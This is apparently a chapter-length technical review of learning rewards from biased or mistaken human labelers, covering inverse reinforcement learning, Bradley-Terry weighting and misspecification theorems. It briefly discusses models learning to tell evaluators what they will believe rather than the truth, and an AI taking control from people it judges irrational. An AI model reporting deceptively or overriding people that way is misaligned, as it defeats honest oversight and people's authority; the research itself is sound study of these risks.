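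In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based only on feedback about an AI system's behavior can guarantee honest reports, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The system may instead learn to say what the evaluator would consider true, which earns the same feedback. So using such feedback to train a capable system to report what really happened may not remove the need for belief models.

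The theorem does not rule out Lang and Forré's proposal, which uses activations as well as behavior, but the proposal has a similar weakness. Suppose both versions of the model have activations that represent how good the labeler will think an output is. Putting all the weight on these activations would predict the ratings perfectly, and so would the intended weights. The two solutions disagree about exactly the outputs that mislead the labeler, so the belief model is not complete. More capable models are probably better at predicting what people will think, which could make this problem worse.

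Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated labelers whose features and beliefs are known, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly. They also suggest testing step 1 separately by checking whether interpretable features extracted from the capable model still match people's beliefs when researchers apply them to the altered version. A developer can try the simplest variant now by training one reward model on the logs that labelers saw and another on the full records, then comparing the two on a gold-labeled sample of outputs that misled the labelers.

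## Learning the biases and the reward together

Lang and Forré's method requires someone to supply the labeler's beliefs. If nobody can, the learner could try to infer the labeler's mistakes and values together from the same choices. Most work on this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their actions instead of from labels. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with a branch of economics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices. Researchers in both fields usually assume people pursue their goals rationally apart from random shocks, and even then several rewards can explain the same behavior. The ambiguity is much worse if people also make systematic mistakes.

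### Why choices don't separate errors from values

Suppose a reviewer always picks the more confident of two answers. Two explanations fit:

- The reviewer wants correct answers and takes confidence as proof of correctness.
- The reviewer wants confident answers and always recognizes them.

Both explanations predict the same choice on every pair, so we cannot distinguish them by collecting more comparisons. But a language model should give the first reviewer correct answers and the second reviewer confident ones.

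Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalize this. They explain behavior by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into behavior and contains all of the person's biases and false beliefs. Their argument has six steps:

1. Observation can reveal at most what a person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows this perfectly.
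2. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behavior. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always do what the person does. So behavior alone does not rule out any reward.
3. The learner therefore needs another reason to prefer one pair of planner and reward. The usual choice is simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair.
4. Running the planner on the reward generates the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
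5. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behavior. One combines the planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and assumes that the person maximizes immediate reward.
6. A sensible pair contains extra information, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision, so it is more complex than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 2, 4 and 5 for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Step 6 is a conjecture, but the argument depends little on it. Even if a person's goals and biases give the shortest description of their behavior, an absurd pair can use the same description to compute the behavior and then attribute all of it to the planner, so the sensible pair can at best be as simple as the absurd one.

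Choosing the simplest explanation also does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. A planner that makes the worst choices for the opposite reward behaves exactly like one that makes the best choices for the true reward, and is about equally simple. Assuming that people do better than chance solves this problem, and it solves the same problem with naming the classes in Dawid-Skene. That assumption does not help with the confident answers, because both explanations describe a reviewer who is trying to choose well.

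Seeing how people decide could help separate their biases from their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him, and she could make the same call in either case. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants money. If she estimates them from Bob's behavior and calls when they are bad, she wants to lose. But interpreting her procedure requires knowing what its internal quantities represent, which is also the difficulty with using a language model's activations.

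### Who decides that a choice is a mistake?

Calling a choice a mistake implies that the person really wanted something else. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value. Treating the wish, rather than the habit, as what the smoker really wants is a judgment about the smoker, though the smoker agrees with it.

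When labelers lack a fact, developers can test whether a preference was a mistake by telling them the fact and asking again. If a reviewer chose a confident answer but rejects it after learning that it is wrong, the first choice was a mistake. If the reviewer still prefers it, confidence may be part of what they value. This test gives the labeler the final say, and developers can try it on a small sample.

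It works less well when people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people favor certainty in a way that contradicts expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In other research, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and the order of survey questions affected what people said they valued. So even the labeler's own judgment can depend on how and when someone asks.

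Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative" because no amount of observation can supply them. Getting them wrong could be serious. The researchers point out that an AI system that serves people's inferred preferences would have a reason to take control away from anyone it considers irrational.

### Do modest assumptions suffice?

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward might let a learner infer the rest from enough data. This is consistent with their theorem, which covers only learners that assume nothing beyond simplicity. The approach depends on whether the assumptions are true of real labelers and strong enough to determine the reward.

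Even if we know the planner completely, behavior determines the reward only up to a "potential", according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). We can choose any function Φ of the situation and add to each step's reward the discounted value of Φ after the step minus its value before. Over a whole sequence these additions cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting point, so they do not affect any choice. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

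Other assumptions are sometimes too weak to guarantee that the reward can be inferred. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two versions of the assumption that the person starts out acting badly and improves with experience. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

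### Naming the biases in advance

Evans and colleagues limit the planner to a short list of deviations from rationality. People may have false beliefs about the world, and they may overvalue immediate rewards. In their model of impatience, called hyperbolic discounting, a reward U that is d steps away feels like

U / (1 + k · d)

where k measures impatience. With k = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.4 against 3.2).

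For example, suppose someone sets off for a vegetarian cafe five minutes away, reaches a donut shop after three minutes and goes in. Let donuts be worth 10 and the cafe U, with k = 1. At the start, the cafe is more attractive only if U/6 > 10/4, so U must be above 15. One minute before the donut shop, the donuts are more attractive only if U/4 < 10/2, so U must be below 20. If the person didn't foresee this change of mind, the cafe is worth between 15 and 20 to them, although they ended up eating donuts.

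The method assigns a prior probability to each combination of values, beliefs, impatience and random noise, then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. In one test, an agent chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, whereas a model without impatience inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three choices, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is too close to an even split to show that people agree with the model.

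Agreement with people's judgments is also a doubtful standard, because people may misjudge what others want in the same way. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority.

The learner's list of possible biases must include the one the person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, works through the night and still misses the deadline, having underestimated how long the work would take. A learner whose list includes only impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night.

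### Learning one bias from many tasks

Shah and colleagues learn the planner from data instead of listing biases. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the learner knows the person's reward in some of those tasks or the person is close to optimal.

If some rewards are known, the method first trains a neural network to predict the person's behavior from those rewards. It then freezes the network and, for each remaining task, searches for the reward that best predicts the person's behavior. If no rewards are known, the method first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

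They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. Half of them always took the action that seemed best to them, and the other half acted partly at random. Within each half, one was unbiased and five had a bias such as impatience or overconfidence. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner earned when it pursued the inferred reward.

| Method | Consistent people | Partly random people | Average |
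|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume noisy rational choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn the planner with neither | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume near-optimal choices, exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Without either further assumption, the method inferred useless rewards but predicted behavior best. For the unbiased, consistent person, it predicted 72% of actions on new maps, compared with 64% when it started from a near-optimal model of the person. So a developer cannot choose between explanations by checking which one best predicts held-out labels.

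Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps less than the neural network's imprecise planning hurts. This was true for consistent people, for whom an exact planner did better, but for partly random people the exact planner did much worse than either successful learning method. All the people were simulated, and Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that people have the same bias in many tasks.

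In labeling, a batch of gold-labeled items serves the same purpose as a task with a known reward. Starting from the assumption that people act near-optimally corresponds to assuming that labelers are mostly right. That assumption fails when most of them share a mistake.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to predict the reward directly from a person's behavior, using examples for which the reward is known. With enough data, this gives the best possible guess of the reward, and it performed close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The network can learn from any kind of behavior, even gestures, but the relationship between behavior and reward must stay the same after training. RLHF may break this condition by changing the answers that labelers see, as happened in the QuALITY experiment.

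### Inferring beliefs about how the world works

Another approach assumes that people choose sensibly given what they believe, and treats only their beliefs and values as unknown. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first use tasks with known goals to infer a user's mistaken beliefs about how actions change the world. They then use those beliefs to interpret the user's behavior when the goal is unknown. In a simulation, this recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did not.

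Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer beliefs and rewards together from people's ratings of a robot. They assume that a person uses their own reward and beliefs to imagine how the robot ought to act, and rates the robot by how closely it follows that plan.

Suppose someone wants the robot to go to the top of a grid but believes that its up and down controls are reversed. They approve when it presses "down", so a learner that assumes their beliefs are correct infers that they want it to go to the bottom. The two explanations can be distinguished once the robot is at the top, because only someone who wants it at the bottom would still want it to press "down". Ratings from many positions can therefore reveal the mistaken belief, provided that the person holds the same belief at every position.

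In a simulation with reversed controls, Gong and Zhang's method inferred a reward at a distance of 12.2 from the true reward. A version that assumed beliefs were correct inferred roughly the opposite of the true reward, at a distance of 26.7.

They also asked people to rate a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 valid participants in each. People who saw the humanoid expected more spills, although it was less likely to spill, and said they cared more about it getting wet. The method inferred both differences correctly from the ratings, while the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that people cared less about the humanoid getting wet. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random guess about which group cared more would be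 right half the time.

Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only if we do not know how people turn values and beliefs into decisions. But specifying how they do so does not help much if their beliefs can be anything. For any reward that makes some places better than others, a person could believe, in each place, that the action they approve of leads straight to the best place and every other action leads to the worst. Whatever they approve of is then the best choice given their beliefs, so almost any reward can explain their approval. In practice, the prior over beliefs and rewards therefore has to rule out such explanations. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution is not unique and that their method relies on such built-in assumptions.

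### Estimating reliability from outside

A developer can also use outside information about which labels to trust. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the Bradley-Terry model according to how closely they expect a labeler's choice to match the labeler's true preferences. Where labelers cannot judge well, β is low, so the choice has little effect on the learned reward. In their test, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods.

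This can correct a shared misconception if labelers judge some items well. Suppose they recognize correct answers to easy questions but favor confident wording on hard ones. With one β for all questions, the reward model learns to reward both correctness and confident wording. If β is low for hard questions, the model learns mainly from the easy ones and can apply what it learns to the hard ones.

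Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust β for each choice instead of each question. A language-model judge estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = σ(k · (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is 0.95 at D = 0.3, 0.5 at D = 0.4 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. This comes close to deleting the choices that look biased.

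The main dataset has about 29,000 multiple-choice questions that tempt people into one of 29 biases. Horter and colleagues kept two options per question, treating the least biased as correct. They created four labels for each question themselves instead of collecting them from people, with three labels for the biased option and one for the correct option. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. They also tried other ratios of biased to correct labels.

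| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels per correct one, using the judge to set β raised accuracy by 25 percentage points from 42.4% before fine-tuning, whereas accuracy collapsed with β fixed at 1. Other fixed values and random values of β did about as badly.

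### What drives the improvement

The failure with a fixed β was inevitable. Let m be the reward of the correct option minus that of the biased one. With one correct label and n biased ones, the reward model maximizes

log σ(β_c · m) + n · log σ(−β_b · m)

where β_c applies to the correct label and β_b to the biased ones. At m = 0, the slope of this expression is (β_c − n · β_b)/2, so the correct option gets the higher reward only if β_c is more than n times β_b. If the two are equal, the biased option wins whenever n is above 1. Changing a fixed β only rescales the rewards, so trying 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 could not have helped. Random values unrelated to correctness would not be expected to help either. The gap between 67.6% and 1.8% shows that the judge provided useful information, but not that labelers did.

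Every question had the same three-to-one split, so the method could not use the labels to tell which option was correct. The labels only created a majority that the judge's verdict had to outweigh. When each option had one label, there was no majority, and the fine-tuned model was right 82.7% of the time. The judge picked the more biased option in 82.2% of held-out pairs. These figures come from different questions, but they are what we would expect if the model learned the judge's verdicts.

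The results for each type of bias are consistent with this. The judge was more than 85% accurate on 21 types, and all of them improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates a noisy judge, because β still favored correct choices on balance after they added noise to the judge's scores. But they did not train models with the noisy scores.

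The judge also needed gold labels. It sometimes got the direction of a bias wrong, so the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each of the 29 types, or 580 gold labels in total, to decide whether to reverse its scores. They also used a validation set with known answers to choose k and θ. Applying the same correction elsewhere requires knowing which bias each question is likely to trigger.

Fine-tuning did not always produce an accurate model, even when the judge was accurate. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the judge, GPT-5.2 Thinking, identified the biased option 98% of the time, but the fine-tuned model answered only 49.2% of the test questions correctly. This was 8 percentage points better than before fine-tuning, but with 21 test questions the difference could be due to chance.

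Horter and colleagues also used the smaller dataset to test a β that depends only on the question. With it, the model got 9.4% right, about the same as with a fixed β. They take this as a weakness of adjusting β by question, which is the approach Singhal and colleagues use. But most of the labels for each question were wrong, so there were no reliable questions to learn from. The result is therefore weak evidence about datasets in which labelers judge some questions well.

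### Downweighting a label or inverting it

Lowering β makes a label weaker evidence for the labeler's choice but never turns it into evidence against that choice. If all four labels favored the biased option, the reward model would still prefer that option at any positive β. Downweighting therefore works only if some labels on the same question or similar ones are correct.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives doubtful labels less weight, but it uses the preference data to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. Like Dawid-Skene, it may therefore fail when nearly all labelers share a mistake.

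Inverting a label treats it as evidence for the option that the labeler rejected. This corresponds to a negative β, or to a flip rate above one half. Suppose 75 of 100 labels are biased and 25 are correct, and a judge identifies which are which with 82% accuracy. Deleting the labels judged biased leaves 20.5 correct labels and 13.5 biased ones, so 60% of the remainder are correct. Inverting them instead makes 82% of all the labels correct. With this mix of labels, the judge's accuracy must exceed 75% for deletion to leave a correct majority, but only 50% for inversion to do so.

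However, inverting labels on the judge's advice removes the labelers' influence altogether. The label stays if the judge approves of the labeler's choice and switches to the other option if not, so the final label is always the option the judge favors.

A developer can instead use a gold sample to find the kinds of comparison that labelers usually get wrong, and reverse their choices only on those. The labelers still provide the information about each comparison. In Horter and colleagues' simulation, anyone who knew that most labels were wrong could have reversed the majority verdict and answered every training question correctly without a judge.

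### Is the judge modeling the labelers?

In Horter and colleagues' method, β depends on how biased the judge considers the chosen response, not on who the labeler is or what they know or believe. Although they describe the method as accounting for human irrationality, it can therefore work by replacing the labelers' opinion with the judge's.

The most informative missing baseline is a reward model trained only on the judge's calibrated verdicts. Horter and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random values of β and with the model before fine-tuning, but none of these comparisons separates the judge's contribution from the labelers'. If training on the judge's verdicts alone did as well, the human labels would have added nothing. It might even do better, since the results got worse as the share of biased labels rose. Another useful baseline would be a model trained only on the gold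 labels the method already uses.

Replacing labelers with a judge may be reasonable when logic determines the correct answer. In one famous experiment, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the smaller dataset also covers the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already invested. Someone who finishes a project for that reason may be making a mistake, or may value finishing what they start. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational, but those experiments also rely on a standard of what is rational.

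A judge could still contribute to a real model of labelers if it could detect what misleads people even when it cannot determine the right answer. For instance, it might detect that confident wording in a response hides a missing step, while only an expert can tell whether the conclusion is correct. Lowering β for non-experts who chose that response would then give the experts' choices more weight. Testing this would require real labels on questions the judge cannot reliably answer by itself.

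## What happens when the error model is wrong

A wrong correction can be worse than none. In the running example, reviewers accept 65% of a batch in which 50% of the answers are correct. Suppose a developer assumes that reviewers simply slip on 10% of answers, correct or not. The assumed acceptance rates are then 90% for correct answers and 10% for wrong ones, which gives

(0.65 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.69

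The correction increased the overestimate from 15 percentage points to 19. Symmetric slips pull an acceptance rate toward 50%, so correcting for them moves the estimate away from 50%. But the reviewers' actual errors had raised the rate from 50% to 65%, so the correction moved the estimate further from the true rate.

Measuring the error rate more carefully doesn't help if the developer assumes the wrong type of error. The reviewers misjudge 10% of the correct half of the answers and 40% of the wrong half, or 25% overall. A developer who knew the 25% rate exactly but assumed symmetric errors would get an even worse estimate.

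| Assumed acceptance of correct answers | Assumed acceptance of wrong answers | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 0% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 75% | 25% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% | 58% |
| 90% | 40% (true) | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 38% |

A developer who knows that reviewers mostly err by accepting wrong answers has much more room for error. If the 90% is right, any assumed false acceptance rate from 19% to 51% gives a better estimate than no correction. The developer still cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone which row is right.

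### Treating a biased person as a noisy one

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. A rational planner values each situation by the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Chan and colleagues altered one part of this calculation at a time to simulate people who chose noisily, overestimated their control over chance events, were too optimistic or pessimistic, weighed losses differently from gains, cared mainly about the peak of an experience, or neglected the future in one of three ways.

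Chan and colleagues first tested the learner in 20 small random worlds, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behavior and calculated the exact probability of every reward by Bayes' rule, so approximations could not explain its mistakes. They scored it by log loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the true reward. Giving all 64 rewards equal probability results in a log loss of 4.2. A learner that becomes confident in the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of only 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9, which is worse than if it had learned nothing.

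Learners usually assume that people are rational but noisy. When the people were systematically biased instead, the damage from this wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases under the right model. For example, a person in a grid world who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a bigger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

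In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that treated the person's errors as random. So did a learner that mistook looking only a fixed number of steps ahead for discounting the future too steeply, or the reverse. But these learners had an exact formula for each bias. Shah and colleagues had to learn the planner from data, and found smaller benefits.

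### Why biased behavior can reveal more

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the learner models the bias correctly. This was true for seven of the eight types of bias, at one or more strengths of each. The exception was the bias that changes how people perceive gains and losses.

This is because a rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, using four rewards that differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while the others merged. The short-sighted driver's mistake therefore reveals how much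 they value speed.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Return from pursuing the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of 1.386, so watching the most far-sighted driver taught the learner almost nothing. Watching the most short-sighted driver helped as much as narrowing the four rewards down to two. The last two columns come from a different method, which fits a single reward. Chan and colleagues started that method's search at the true reward, so its figures are probably optimistic.

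A labeler who always picks the better of two answers reveals which has the higher reward, but not by how much. A Bradley-Terry labeler sometimes picks the worse answer, and how often this happens also reveals the size of the gap, but only to a learner that knows β, the parameter that sets how quickly errors become rarer as the gap grows. In general, a learner needs a precise model of the bias to get this extra information.

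### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the actions the person might take, of the log of the ratio between each action's true probability and its assumed probability.

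The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, some true pattern of behavior is as close to the model as we like, makes each recorded action the person's single most likely one, and yet leads to a badly wrong reward. The inferred reward can be off by about half the width of the whole range of possible rewards. (The paper states a somewhat larger bound, which cannot hold if the inferred reward lies in the middle of the range.)

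In one of their examples, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The unknown parameter θ is close to 0 if they like low numbers and close to 1 if they like high ones. The learner's model is correct except that, when θ is near 0, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny window around 1. If the window is narrow enough, the person still hardly ever picks a number there, so the divergence between the model and their actual behavior is negligible. But if θ is near 0 and the only recorded choice is 1, the learner wrongly infers that θ is near 1. A small divergence doesn't prevent this error because it averages over every choice the person might make, while the inference depends only on the recorded one.

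Such a bias has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Their encouraging theorem rules it out by assuming that behavior is strongly log-concave in the reward. If we plot the log-probability of any action against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

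where D is the divergence between the person's behavior and the model at the true reward. With unlimited data, the reason is fairly simple:

1. At the true reward, the assumed model fits the data worse than the real process does, by an average log-likelihood of D.
2. No reward can make the assumed model fit better than the real process. The inferred reward therefore beats the true one by at most D.
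3. The inferred reward is at the peak of a curve with curvature c or more. If it is a distance x from the true reward, it must beat the true reward by at least (c/2) · x².

So x² is at most 2D/c. Since the bound applies to the squared error, halving the distance can require reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value.

The theorem gives little protection when the model omits a mistake that most labelers share, because such a model is not close to correct. Suppose a right answer is truly worth 1 more than a confident wrong one, but 70% of labelers prefer the wrong one. The Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the right one. The divergence is then 0.40 and the curvature is at least 0.20 over the relevant range, so the theorem bounds the error at about 2.0. The fitted model puts the right answer 0.85 below the wrong one, so the actual error is 1.85.

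Log-concavity can also fail for ordinary behavior. Hong and colleagues construct a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if the goal is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up may therefore value the goal very little or very much, and a small error in the model can switch the inference from one to the other.

They also bound D for two biases, but the bounds are very loose. If a person has false beliefs about how actions change the world, the bound multiplies the error in those beliefs by 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount rate, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. In the paper's grid worlds, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000.

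The experiments are more reassuring, because a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward in every case. In three grid worlds, the learner had to infer the value of the goal from simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer where a spacecraft was supposed to land from simulated pilots who misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning to fly.

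Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play toward this imitation, the inferred landing site got steadily closer to the real one. However, mixing in more of the imitation always moves the assumed model toward the right one, and a developer who adds a plausible bias to a model has no such guarantee. The unknown reward was also a single number in each task, which limited the ways the inference could go wrong.

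### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong assumptions are harmless even in the worst case. They count an assumption as harmless if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or at least has the same best policies.

A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no error in that assumption. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, the sequential counterpart of the Bradley-Terry model, recovers the right ranking with any positive β, because a wrong β only rescales the reward. If only the best policy matters, the person can deviate from the model in any way, as long as the best action is always the most likely one. This condition fails when most labelers make the same mistake.

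None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about how actions change the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error in either can leave the learned reward far from the true one. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a learned reward at that distance from the true one is hardly better than a random pick. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

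The "potential" ambiguity from the previous section is harmless only if the learner assumes the right discount rate. Suppose a traveler can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. The learner assumes a discount rate of 0.95, but the traveler's is 0.90. A change to the reward adds 95 for reaching the stop and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. At the assumed rate, the change is worth 95 − 0.95 · 100 = 0 and cannot affect behavior, so the learner has no way to rule it out. At the true rate, it makes stopping more attractive by 95 − 0.90 · 100 = 5. Multiplying both the addition and the subtraction by 100 raises this difference to 500, but the change is still worth 0 at the assumed rate.

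Beliefs about the world cause the same problem. Suppose that on slippery ground, a step to the right takes someone straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. An observer can't tell the two rewards apart from behavior on slippery ground, but on firm ground, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

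These results seem to contradict the experiments by Hong and colleagues only because the two papers make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, including strange ones with large bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate point out is rarely true. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For instance, a wrong discount rate does no harm if only one transition earns a reward. The problem also matters less for a reward model that scores a whole chatbot response at once, because there is no discount rate.

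### Wrong assumptions about what people noticed

An error model can also be wrong about which options people considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger pack in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

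One study simulated people demonstrating routes through grid worlds, and varied which routes the person and the robot thought were available. If the person would choose the same route from either set, the robot's mistakes about the options neither help nor hurt on average. The robot is as likely to gain from overestimating the options as to lose from underestimating them. The worst results occurred when only the robot knew about the best route and each also had other options that the other lacked. The robot could then treat the person's choice as the worst possible one for their true reward, and learn the opposite of what they wanted.

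Comparisons make the options explicit, but labelers may not consider them fully. Someone who runs out of time may read only the first half of a long answer. If the answer is wrong because of an error in the second half, their choice doesn't show how much they mind such errors.

### More data can strengthen a wrong conclusion

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She cares about it but puts it off until the last day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting only lowers the reward. So a learner that assumes rationality with some noise takes each day of waiting as further evidence that the task isn't worth the effort to her. In their simulation, this learner was very confident of that after six days, while a learner that also allowed for procrastination never became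 confident.

When Alice finally does the task, the first learner infers that her behavior was very noisy, not that she procrastinated. Its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started, so it has learned almost nothing about her values from nine days of observations.

As in Shah and colleagues' experiments, good predictions don't show that the inferred values are right. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy the task predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if it gets a few details of the plan wrong, it will predict worse than the model with the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the predictions that depend most on a person's values and focusing on getting those right. For labelers, these would include comparisons between a confident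 wrong answer and a hesitant right one, which may be rare in the data.

### A noise filter that assumes the wrong noise

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested a method built for random errors on errors that follow a pattern. The method, RIME, trains a reward model on comparisons between clips of a simulated robot. It removes or reverses labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions.

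The main tasks were to make three simulated robots walk or run. A program labeled pairs of clips by comparing their true reward, and the researchers reversed 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the labels. Under uniform noise, every label was equally likely to be wrong. Under margin noise, the errors fell on the pairs that the reward model was least sure about. Magnitude-hybrid noise also depended on how much the robots' joint forces differed between the two clips. The table shows the average final scores with RIME over five runs (higher is better).

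| Task and type of noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, margin | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Walker, magnitude hybrid | 728 | 560 | 338 | 90 |
| HalfCheetah, uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, margin | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah, magnitude hybrid | 522 | 497 | 403 | 79 |
| Quadruped, uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
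| Quadruped, margin | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |
| Quadruped, magnitude hybrid | 478 | 312 | 130 | 58 |

Magnitude-hybrid noise led to lower scores than uniform noise in all 12 comparisons. However, some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and the researchers changed the weighting of the hybrid's two components between settings. Margin noise sharply lowered scores on HalfCheetah but did little harm on Walker. The filter can miss these errors because a wrong label contradicts the reward model's prediction only slightly when that prediction is uncertain.

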